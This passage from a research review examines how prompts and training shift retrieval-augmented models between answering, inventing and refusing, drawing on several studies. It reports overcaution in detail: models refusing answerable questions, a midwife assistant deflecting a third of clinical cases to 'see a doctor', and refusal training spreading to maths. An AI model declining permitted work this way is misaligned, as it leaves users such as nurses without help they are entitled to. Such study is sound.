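Gemini had the most correct answers, but it also answered nearly every canary, and the penalty put it behind OpenAI. The products were about equally accurate when they answered and differed mainly in when they declined.

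Of Gemini's 53 answers to canaries, 33 were true. These still counted as violations because the product was supposed to use only the documents. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, a product that answers from its training would invent answers about private documents, where that training can't help, but they did not test this.

The special rule for canaries changes the ranking. With k = 9, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini, by 0.645 to 0.588. If true answers to canaries counted as correct, Gemini would stay ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.67. The reversal therefore depends on 18 questions and on the decision to penalize a true answer from outside the source as heavily as a false one.

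The instructions also differed. OpenAI's and Gemini's products received a prompt with instructions to use the documents and a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product did not receive the phrase because of how its platform handles instructions, but it declined most often.

Penalised scoring doesn't show whether those refusals were justified, since every abstention scores 0. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 334 times, only 45 of them on canaries. For the other 289, the answer was in the collection, so a customer would call them over-refusals. But in 258 of those 289 cases, the search had returned no sources. The model that wrote the reply probably had nothing to answer from, so it was right to decline, and the fault was in the search.

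The source an evaluator should check answers against depends on what they are evaluating. For a whole product, it is the full collection of documents. For only the model that writes the answers, it is the passages that model received, which Trust-Score uses to label its questions.

### A decision table

An evaluator can label most responses by checking three things: whether the source contains enough for a definite answer, whether the response commits to an answer to the question asked, and whether the source supports every factual claim in the response, apart from accurate remarks about what the source lacks. If a question has several parts, each part needs its own label, because a response can answer one part well and invent an answer to another.

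The first three examples below respond to "What is the cabin limit for power banks?", which the baggage page covers. The rest respond to the question about the 20,000 mAh power bank, which can't be answered from the page alone.

| Answer in the source? | Attempted? | Supported? | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Grounded answer | "100 Wh, or up to 160 Wh with approval." |
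| Yes | Yes | No | Invention or misreading | "120 Wh." |
| Yes | No | Either | Over-refusal if it claims that it can't answer; otherwise evasive | "The page gives no limit", or "Please check with the airline" |
| No | Yes | Yes | Answer to a different question, or a mistake in the labels | "Yes, you can bring a power bank of up to 100 Wh." |
| No | Yes | No | Invention if nothing supports it; outside knowledge if it is true | Reply E (invented rule); replies C and D (voltage from general knowledge) |
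| No | No | Yes, or no claims | Justified refusal if it names the gap; otherwise evasive | Reply A; reply B |
| No | No | No | Refusal with a false explanation, such as a premise denial | "Power banks with an mAh rating don't exist." |

The three facts are the same for C and D. To tell them apart, the evaluator also has to record whether the response labels its outside knowledge.

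## How far can instructions in the prompt shift the balance?

A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes data and computing power. An airline unhappy with its assistant's answers about power banks would probably start by rewording the source restriction.

The table lists four common kinds of instruction and the reply each should produce if the model follows it exactly. The middle column shows replies to the passenger with the 20,000 mAh power bank. The last column shows replies to someone who asks "What is the cabin limit?" when the page misprints 100 Wh as 10 Wh.

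| Instruction | 20,000 mAh power bank | Limit on the misprinted page |
|---|---|---|
| **Source only:** answer from the page or say that you can't | "The page doesn't say." | "10 Wh." |
| **Prefer the source:** use general knowledge only where the page is silent | Reply D: yes, because it holds 74 Wh | "10 Wh." |
| **Label additions:** answer from the page and mark anything else | Reply C: yes, most likely, with the voltage marked as general knowledge | "10 Wh. (Not from the page: airlines usually allow 100 Wh, so this may be a misprint.)" |
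| **Name the gap:** answer what the page covers and state what is missing | Reply A: the two rules, and a note that the page has no conversion | "10 Wh." |

The "source only" and "name the gap" instructions allow the model to use the same facts, but only the "name the gap" answer tells the passenger the rules that the page does contain. Of the four instructions, only labelling gives the model an obvious way to report a suspected error in the page.

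Real prompts are often less clear. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses two prompts. The strict one requires the model to use "ONLY the information in CONTEXT" and to respond "I don't know" if that isn't enough. The loose one asks the model to answer using the context, but doesn't specify whether it may add information from elsewhere.

### Do models use the source that the prompt names?

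In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) varied only the instruction. Five models answered 100 factual questions, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. One instruction was to use only the document. The other was to use their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of replies that repeated the false answer.

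| Model | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

These shares seem to exclude replies that gave neither the false answer nor the expected one. The same study's breakdown implies shares of about 41% for Llama and 63% for DeepSeek over all 100 questions under the second prompt. By either calculation, every model followed the document when told to, but only the three commercial models reliably disregarded it when told to.

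Longer and more convincing passages are harder for a model to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions on which real sources disagree, and told it to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge. When the passage agreed with the answer the model had previously favoured, the model gave that answer 89.2% of the time. This fell to 71.8% when the passage made an implausible case against that answer, and to 33.7% when the case was plausible.

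The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also had limits. Under it, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate on implausible passages than on ones consistent with its prior knowledge. In one implausible passage, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Sun and colleagues also varied how strongly they worded the instructions. This changed overall accuracy, but models still did worse when the passage contradicted their prior knowledge.

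Both studies test sources that contradict what the model learned in training, not sources that leave information out. The baggage page doesn't contradict anything the model learned about voltage, so a "prefer the source" instruction should cause less trouble there than these results suggest.

Labelling is harder to assess. One task in *Task Matters* comes close to testing it, because the model must report both the passage's view and its own. But the model chooses from four prepared answers, so the task doesn't test whether it can mark the origin of each claim in a reply it writes itself. In a related task, the model receives two passages that disagree and must acknowledge both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible, slightly below the 60.9 of OLMo2-13B, a small open model.

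Models will probably also omit some labels. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues studied, models mostly failed to recognize sentences that depended on outside knowledge. A claim without a label may therefore still have come from the model's training.

### MAM-AI: when caution is the problem

MAM-AI is a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, many of whom work with little specialist support and unreliable internet access. It runs entirely on an Android device. For each question, it retrieves three passages from 87 clinical guideline documents. Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, uses them to write an answer with citations. Ren (2026) describes the system in *MAM-AI* as a research prototype that has not yet been field-tested.

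In 32.7% of 312 test cases written by nurses in Kenya, the model with the original prompt told the user to see a doctor instead of explaining what to do. That answer is of little use to a nurse-midwife who is treating the patient.

Ren redesigned the prompt to:

- tell the model that the user is a trained clinician, not a patient;
- allow every clinical question, including those that mention another place, such as Kenya;
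- require concrete first steps before any advice to refer the patient;
- permit standard drugs and typical doses, with a reminder to check the local protocol;
- prefer treatments that are available and affordable locally.

Under the new prompt, if the retrieved passages aren't relevant, the model should also say so and answer from established medical knowledge. It should cite any document it uses. This rule is a form of "label additions".

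The table compares the two prompts on the Kenyan cases for Gemma 4 and two other models. "Key facts" is the share of facts in an expert's answer that the model's answer also included.

| Model | Prompt | Key facts | Deflected | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Original | 13.9% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| | Redesigned | 27.9% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Original | 29.7% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
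| | Redesigned | 35.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Original | 29.5% | 0.3% | 8.3% | 1 |
| | Redesigned | 42.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0 |

The redesign doubled the amount of correct guidance in Gemma 4's answers, but they still left out most of the key facts. Potentially harmful answers rose from 40 to 49. The one "dangerous" answer gave advice on a choking child, which Claude Opus 4.8 classified on review as standard first aid.

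The same prompt produced a worse trade-off for Gemma 3n. The model rarely deflected to begin with, so the prompt had little caution to remove and mainly led to more specific claims, some of them badly wrong. Opus judged about 10 of the 11 dangerous answers to be real errors. One gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Adding a consultation structure to the prompt raised Gemma 3n's dangerous answers to 15. With Qwen, a far larger model, the same addition cut potentially harmful answers to 4.2% and raised the share of key facts to 55.3%.

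All of these scores come from language models, and no clinician has checked the answers. However, Ren compared the main judge with physicians on a separate medical benchmark and found it slightly stricter.

#### Was the source restriction to blame?

"See a doctor" doesn't describe what the guidelines contain, which already suggests medical caution. A comparison without retrieved passages gives stronger evidence. Gemma 4 had no source to be restricted to, yet the redesigned prompt still raised its share of key facts from 17.8% to 32.8%. That 15-point gain is about the same as the 14-point gain with passages, so most of the improvement came from removing medical caution and confusion about the user and the scope. The test doesn't show how much each change contributed.

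With either prompt, Gemma 4 gave fewer key facts when it had passages than when it had none. In one example, two questions described the same pregnant patient, one using "severe nausea" and the other "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. For the first question, the search found a passage that named several drugs, and the answer listed them. For the second, it found a passage that named a steroid but referred to the anti-sickness drug only as "an antiemetic", and the answer named no drugs.

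The prompt allowed the model to name standard drugs, but the model didn't. The prompt's rule for using outside knowledge may have been too narrow, because it covers irrelevant passages but not relevant ones that are incomplete. The airline's page is relevant but incomplete, so a similar rule might leave it unclear whether the airline's assistant could supply the voltage.

#### What the redesign did to faithfulness

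In a separate test, Ren gave the models passages rated as highly relevant to each of 2,989 questions. A detector model flagged answers that might be unfaithful, and GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers by their main problem. The counts for Gemma 4 follow.

| Main problem | Original prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27 | 7 |
| Omission | 63 | 26 |
| Unsupported addition | 28 | 55 |
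| Contradiction of the passages | 51 | 44 |

Ren concludes that the prompt turned refusals into unsupported additions. The totals are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because they don't show how individual answers changed between prompts. Omissions fell even more than refusals.

Only additions and contradictions count as unfaithful. Together they rose from 79 to 99, or from 2.6% to 3.3% of all answers, a small increase compared with the doubling of key facts. The true rates are probably higher, because the detector misses some failures. An estimate based on 50 unflagged answers for each prompt puts them at 19.1% and 23.1%. Ren considers these figures unreliable because the judge penalised sound medical detail that was not in the three passages. GPT-5's categories also don't separate additions the model openly labelled from those it didn't.

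Gemma 3n's flagged refusals rose from 14 to 103 with the same redesigned prompt, even though its deflections on the Kenyan cases fell. Developers therefore need to retest the prompt when they change the model.

### Missing passages and misleading ones

"Source only" prompts usually include a rule for declining to answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested such a rule on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt included an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages, and some also included an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

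The models received the same questions with different passages. In the "missing" condition, the passages were related to the question but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage supported a false answer. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", for example, Setiawan replaced the singer's name, Tami Lynn, with "Anne Archer" and changed nothing else in the passage.

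When the answer was missing, models with the abstention rule answered at most 1% of the questions. Even models without it usually answered fewer than 4%, probably because the required output format made them choose between "answer" and "abstain". Fasolino found that a small Llama model also abstained whenever its passages were off-topic.

When the passages were misleading, by contrast, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions on average with the abstention rule, compared with 58.2% without it. The rate ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and the question set. About 63% of the answers repeated the planted falsehood, and only 3% were right.

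A misleading passage meets the rule's requirement that the passages contain enough information, so a model that answers "Anne Archer" is arguably following its instructions, just as an assistant that reports the misprinted 10 Wh limit would be. Telling the models to reason step by step about sufficiency lowered the answer rate only to 37.8% and made them decline more questions they could have answered.

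Setiawan also had the models answer each question a second time without passages, and made the system abstain if the two answers conflicted. This lowered the rate to 13.3%, but the system then declined about half of the questions that the models had been able to answer from good passages. The study doesn't test large models, which contain more knowledge and might detect more of the planted errors.

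Large models have trouble even with ordinary gaps in the documents when the task is more complicated. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 983 test cases built from 491 real queries to business systems. The prompts combined rules about the assistant's role, reply format and use of evidence. When the documents didn't contain the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 13 models but declined only 42.7% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6% of the time. When documents contradicted each other, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, recognised the conflict in 44.3% of cases.

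When prompts included explicit rules for handling evidence, all 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts, but only two declined to answer significantly more often when information was missing. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas recognising a gap requires a harder judgement about whether the evidence is enough. They didn't assign the rules at random, so other differences between the prompts may have contributed. The comparison for missing information also had only 69 cases without such rules, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

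The small models in Setiawan's study look much better at declining to answer than these larger ones, but the two tests differ in much the same way as RefusalBench and GaRAGe do. The small models had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining, while the larger ones were asked to write longer, structured replies to business prompts.

How a prompt presents the passages may matter too. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, found that five models abstained much less appropriately when retrieved passages were given in a structured data format with a long set of policies. A plain-text prompt with the same passages removed the problem. Both the format and the instructions changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

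A model is also less likely to follow every instruction when a prompt combines several. On queries with many irrelevant documents, the best model in Miao and colleagues' study followed 83.8% of individual rules but followed every rule in only 26.8% of its replies. Small, independent chances of missing each rule could produce a gap that large. If a prompt had eight rules and a model had an 83.8% chance of following each one, it would follow all eight in about 24% of replies (0.838⁸). An airline that adds rules about labels, gaps, tone and format to one prompt should expect the assistant to miss some of them.

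### Which shifts can a developer rely on?

Prompts most dependably shift answers towards what the source states. A short "only the document" instruction worked on every recent model that Jeripity Venkata tested, but the models then repeated the document's errors. Prompts can also remove caution unrelated to the source, if the model was too cautious to begin with and is accurate enough to be specific. They are much less dependable at getting a model to notice that a relevant document is incomplete, even with leading models from late 2025. "Name the gap" and "label additions" instructions both require the model to notice this, so they are likely to work on some questions and fail without warning on others.

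A stricter rule also lowers the share of correct answers. *PrismRAG* (2025) measured this with Llama 3.3 70B on questions about web pages. All the prompts allowed the model to apologise if the references were inadequate, and one also stressed "I don't know" in its step-by-step instructions. Compared with an otherwise similar prompt, it lowered correct answers from 69.2% to 63.2% and hallucinations from 18.7% to 15.5%, but raised refused or incomplete answers from 12.1% to 21.4%.

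Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses k points. A stricter rule then raises the total score only if k is greater than the number of right answers lost for each wrong one avoided.

| Study | Change | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Worthwhile if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrismRAG* | Stress "I don't know" | 6.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.9 |
| Fasolino | Restrict the model to retrieved passages | 6.1 points | 6.1 points | 1.0 |
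| Setiawan | Add a rule for abstaining | 5.7 points | 6.7 points | 0.8 |

Setiawan's row covers only questions with good passages, so it leaves out the rule's benefit when passages are misleading. Fasolino's comparison changed the passages as well as the instruction. The figures are specific to these models and questions, but a developer can calculate the same ratio from a few hundred labelled questions of their own. A k above 2 is probably justified for the airline, because a wrong "yes" could lead to a passenger losing a power bank at the security check, but probably not for a question about whether a bag comes in blue.

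## What does training for faithfulness or refusal cost in answers?

Training changes a model's parameters, which a prompt cannot do, so it might teach the model to notice gaps that it misses when a prompt tells it to look. Developers have three main ways to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and learns from their scores.

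### Examples that end in "I don't know"

To teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning, a developer replaces some answers in the training examples with "I don't know". The result depends on which answers the developer replaces.

The paper that defined sufficient context tested this by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on three versions of a set of 2,000 questions with retrieved passages. The first version kept every original answer. The second replaced a random 20% of the answers with "I don't know". The third also replaced 20%, but only where the passages were insufficient. The results below are for Musique, the set of multi-step questions.

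| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", where passages were insufficient | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Training with "I don't know" examples lowered both correct answers and abstentions. The same happened on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions.

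The training examples may partly explain this. About 56% of the 2,000 HotpotQA questions, or roughly 1,120, had insufficient passages. Changing 400 answers left about 720 examples that still trained the model to answer from insufficient passages. The researchers also found the training unstable and kept whichever version gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely abstain.

R-tuning, which changes the training answers only for questions the model gets wrong, increased over-refusal in the earlier test of a small Qwen model. Zhou and colleagues also tested in-context fine-tuning, which adds passages to the training examples. The model learned to answer what it already knew and refuse the rest when all the passages were irrelevant, but learned to always answer when they were all relevant.

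The table covers all the test questions, including those the model couldn't answer from memory. The shares are calculated from the published refusal rates and the accuracy of the answers given.

| Passages in the test | Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten irrelevant | None | 11% | 36% | 53% |
| | R-tuning | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| | With irrelevant passages | 33% | 42% | 24% |
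| | With relevant passages | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | None | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| | R-tuning | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| | With irrelevant passages | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| | With relevant passages | 83% | 0% | 17% |

When the search failed, training with irrelevant passages tripled correct answers and halved wrong ones. When the search succeeded, the same training lowered correct answers by 22 points and wrong answers by only one. The model had learned to rely on its memory, so it refused questions that the retrieved passages answered. Training with relevant passages eliminated over-refusal, but only because the model stopped refusing questions altogether.

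An airline would therefore need to know how often its search fails before choosing between these versions. If the search finds the right passage nine times in ten, the original model gives more correct answers than the version trained with irrelevant passages.

Refusal training can also make a model decline tasks outside the training data. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied R-tuning to a small model using factual questions, then tested it on school mathematics problems. After the training, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before.

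The drop in problems solved probably has another cause besides the "I don't know" examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, without any refusals, also cut the share solved to 16.3%, and the model got the rest wrong. Both methods train on answers without reasoning, which may have stopped the model from working through problems. A version trained on the model's own reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", still solved 79.5% of the problems and declined 0.9%.

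### How preference training works

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. For each prompt *x*, here a question with its passages, it needs a preferred response *y⁺* and a rejected response *y⁻*. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all pairs:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

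- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* after prompt *x*.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before training. The ratio of the two measures how much training has changed the response's probability.
- The square brackets contain the change for the preferred response minus the change for the rejected one.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets. A higher value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
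- σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, the brackets contain 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the preferred reply about the power bank is "The page doesn't say" and the rejected one is the invented 20,000 mAh limit. If training doubles the probability of the first and halves that of the second, then with β = 0.1:

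0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5) ≈ 0.14, so the loss falls to −log σ(0.14) ≈ 0.63

The loss depends only on the two responses in each pair, so if every pair contrasts an answer with a refusal, training does not directly teach the model to give a partial answer and say what is missing.

### Trust-Align

Song and colleagues, who devised the Trust-Score metric, used DPO in a training method called Trust-Align. They built its preference pairs in five steps:

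1. They took about 10,000 questions from three existing sets, keeping those that a language model rated as hard to answer without additional information.
2. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents from Wikipedia and the web and picked five that together covered the expected answer as well as all 100 did.
3. They mixed relevant and irrelevant documents in different combinations, which produced about 70,000 question-document pairs. For the unanswerable ones, they used documents that resembled the relevant ones but didn't contain the answer.
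4. For the preferred responses, GPT-4 joined the expected claims and their citations into an answer. Unanswerable questions got a standard refusal.
5. For the rejected responses, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original question sets and collected its mistakes. They ranked the mistakes by severity and kept the worst half.

This left about 19,000 pairs. Before the final selection, there were 40,985 flawed responses, some with more than one error.

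| Error | Responses |
|---|---|
| Leaves out or misstates expected claims | 14,783 |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 13,067 |
| Adds redundant citations | 12,656 |
| Cites passages that don't support the statement | 9,592 |
| Refuses an answerable question | 8,786 |

The method therefore targets over-refusal as well as invention. But its standard refusal contains no claims, only a message that the model couldn't find an answer. A model trained this way has no examples of replies like A, which gives the airline's two rules and then names the missing conversion.

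Trust-Align had a higher Trust-Score than the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3 8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Trust-Align scored 69.2, while FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources, scored 56.7. FRONT answered 99% of the questions, although more than a third were unanswerable.

Trust-Align improved the score for choosing between answering and refusing in all 27 combinations of nine models and three question sets. Answer correctness improved for all nine models on QAMPARI but for only two on ASQA. One reason is that the trained models refused more of the answerable questions. On ASQA, Llama 3.2 3B answered 89% of the answerable questions after Trust-Align and 99% after FRONT.

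Song and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO had the higher Trust-Score in 26 of 27 combinations, mostly because of better citations. For Llama 3 8B on ASQA, the citation score rose from 81.0 to 88.3, while the score for choosing between answering and refusing fell from 66.1 to 65.5. The preference pairs therefore did little to improve that model's choices about when to answer.

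### An independent test

Thakur and colleagues ran two Trust-Align models on their Minecraft questions with one search. The smaller model, based on Qwen2.5 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

The table compares these results with those Song and colleagues obtained for the same two models on ASQA. Some of the rates are calculated from other published scores. The sum of the two rates roughly measures how well a model distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For a model that refuses at random, the sum is 100, however often it refuses.

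| Test | Model | Answerable, attempted (%) | Unanswerable, abstained (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 3B, before | 34 | 84 | 118 |
| | 3B, after | 61 | 71 | 132 |
| | 7B, before | 97 | 17 | 114 |
| | 7B, after | 71 | 62 | 133 |
| Minecraft | 3B, before | 98 | 36 | 134 |
| | 3B, after | 44 | 89 | 133 |
| | 7B, before | 96 | 57 | 153 |
| | 7B, after | 43 | 90 | 133 |

On ASQA, which resembles the training data, both models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The 3B model also answered more readily than before, because the prompt used before training had made it refuse very readily. On the Minecraft questions, training made the 3B model refuse more readily without improving its ability to tell the two kinds apart, and it made the 7B model worse at telling them apart.

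The accuracy of the answers is further evidence of this. If the trained models had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong, their remaining answers should have been more accurate. For the 3B model, accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%. For the 7B model, it fell from 60.5% to 57.4%. On the questions the 7B model declined after training, the original model had been 52.4% accurate.

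Part of the difference between the tests comes from their rules. Trust-Align teaches a model to refuse whenever the documents lack the answer, whereas the Minecraft benchmark also accepts answers from memory. However, the search missed the relevant passage for only 9% of the answerable questions, and the 3B model declined 56% of them. It therefore declined at least 47% of the answerable questions despite having the passage.

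Thakur and colleagues conclude that this kind of training shifts models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself. For each attempt rate, they found the highest rate of correct abstention among 40 other model configurations that attempted answers at least that often. The two Trust-Align models exceeded that rate only at attempt rates far below those of all the other configurations, and by less than the margin of error.

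They also tested Abstain-R1, a 3B model trained by reinforcement learning. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, correctly abstained just as often but attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

Most of the other models in the comparison are much larger, so a small model could improve a great deal and still only match them. Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt template, and with that template the untrained model had a correct-abstention rate of 75.7% and an attempt rate of 75.9%. Compared with that baseline, training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points, which is a real improvement for that model. However, much of its gain over the standard set-up came from the template, which anyone can copy without training.

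### When the source and memory disagree

Preference training can also teach a model to follow its source against its own knowledge. Context-DPO, which Zhou and colleagues cite among methods that emphasise faithfulness to the supplied text, uses passages that contradict what the model learned earlier. It trains the model to favour a response that follows the passage over one that follows its memory. For the airline's misprinted page, "10 Wh" would be the preferred response and "100 Wh" the rejected one.

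This suits summaries, but it would make the airline's assistant more likely to repeat the misprint, unless the preferred response also said that the figure looked wrong. It also doesn't cover the original power-bank question, because the source always contains an answer in pairs about a conflict.

Two experiments described above suggest that models can stop refusing when every training example has an answer in its passages. The Qwen model that Zhou and colleagues trained only with relevant passages never refused, even when all ten test passages were irrelevant. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from Trust-Align's data, both models they tested answered every ASQA question. Training for faithfulness in conflicts therefore probably needs to include examples whose sources don't contain the answer, or it may make models worse at saying when an answer is missing.

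### Rewards for answers and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question and a program or LLM judge scores each one. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, each response gets an "advantage":

Advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

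Wei and colleagues compared two reward schemes. The binary scheme gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as a false answer. The three-level scheme gives 0 for an abstention, which places it above a false answer and below a correct one.

| The other three responses | Abstention's advantage, binary | Abstention's advantage, three-level |
|---|---|---|
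| All wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| One correct, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Two correct, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |

The binary scheme never encourages abstention, but the three-level scheme does when wrong answers would outnumber correct ones. The threshold is 50% because the scheme penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages with retrieval. The abstention column is the share left after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

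| Model | Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No training | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| | Three-level | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No training | 38.6% | 14.9% | 46.5% |
| | Binary | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| | Three-level | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |

Llama gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones when trained with the three-level reward than with no training. The same training cut Qwen's wrong answers by two thirds but lowered its correct answers by one point.

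Both models answered more questions correctly in their binary versions. Llama's three-level version gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers than its binary version, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 0.27 times as much as giving a correct one. For Qwen, the threshold is 0.29. The stricter prompts in the previous section had thresholds of 0.8 to 1.9, so this training lost far fewer correct answers for each wrong answer avoided. The comparison is loose because small models get many of these questions wrong, which leaves many errors to remove.

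The loss of answers grows as a developer trains for more caution. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and tested Llama on CRAG. The second column shows how likely an answer must be to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
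| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced correct answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5 points. Raising it again reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6 points.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for training models that run their own searches. Unlike a fixed reward, which treats every question alike, it changes during training and is higher for abstaining on questions the model seems unlikely to answer correctly. If the model refuses more often than expected across a batch of questions, the reward falls, approaching −1 when over-refusal is severe.

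Like the penalised scoring described earlier, these three schemes don't take into account where a correct answer came from, so they don't train a model to follow a source restriction.

### A reward for naming the gap

Reinforcement learning can also reward more useful refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) wanted a model to explain, when it refuses, what information it would need to answer. In one of their examples, the model must find x² + y, but the problem never defines y. A good response declines to answer and points out that y is undefined.

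They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples, then used GRPO on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems. Apart from a point for the correct format, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without doing so | −1 | 0.3 |

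The −1 for refusing an answerable problem discourages over-refusal, but it also makes a wrong answer score better than an honest "I don't know". The scheme therefore suits training a model to judge whether a problem is solvable, but not whether the model itself can solve it.

The extra 0.7 reward for naming what is missing lets a model decline at a lower level of certainty and still expect a higher reward than it would get by answering. Suppose a model would solve an answerable problem 60% of the time. A bare "I don't know" has the higher expected reward only if the model is at least 84% sure that the problem is unanswerable. If it can also name what is missing, 62% is enough.

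Liang and colleagues report that their model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still performed strongly on answerable ones. They trained it without retrieved passages, which may be why it balanced the two less well on the Minecraft test, where its overall accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the original model.

### Has any method improved both sides?

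Llama trained with the three-level reward gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. Trust-Align improved both models' ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions on ASQA, but the improvement didn't carry over to Minecraft. *GRACE* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for RAG, also reports beating every competing method on the combination of correct answers and reliable refusals. It rewards a model for judging whether the evidence is enough, then for grounding its answer or refusing. The study covers only small models with a single training run each, and the method needs someone to mark the key evidence for every training question.

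The studies also differ in which costs they measured.

| Study | Wrong or unsupported answers | Over-refusal | Partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Counts the supported claims included, but gives no credit for naming a gap |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | Only the total share of abstentions | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Through accuracy and refusal rates | Yes | No, but checks whether a refusal names what is missing |

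Measuring over-refusal is now fairly common, but measuring partial answers is not. A three-level reward has no score between a correct answer and an abstention. Abstain-R1 would reward reply A for naming the gap but not for giving the two rules. A developer who wants replies like A would have to add them to the training data as preferred to both an invented answer and a bare "I don't know".

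## Can a system decide, question by question, when to go beyond the source?

A prompt or a round of training usually sets one policy for every question, but the airline's assistant needs a stricter policy for questions about the cabin limit than for questions about the voltage of a lithium cell. Some methods set the policy for each question as it arrives, without changing the model's parameters. They withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, change how the model weighs the source against its memory, or search for more text before the model answers.

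### Withholding the riskiest answers

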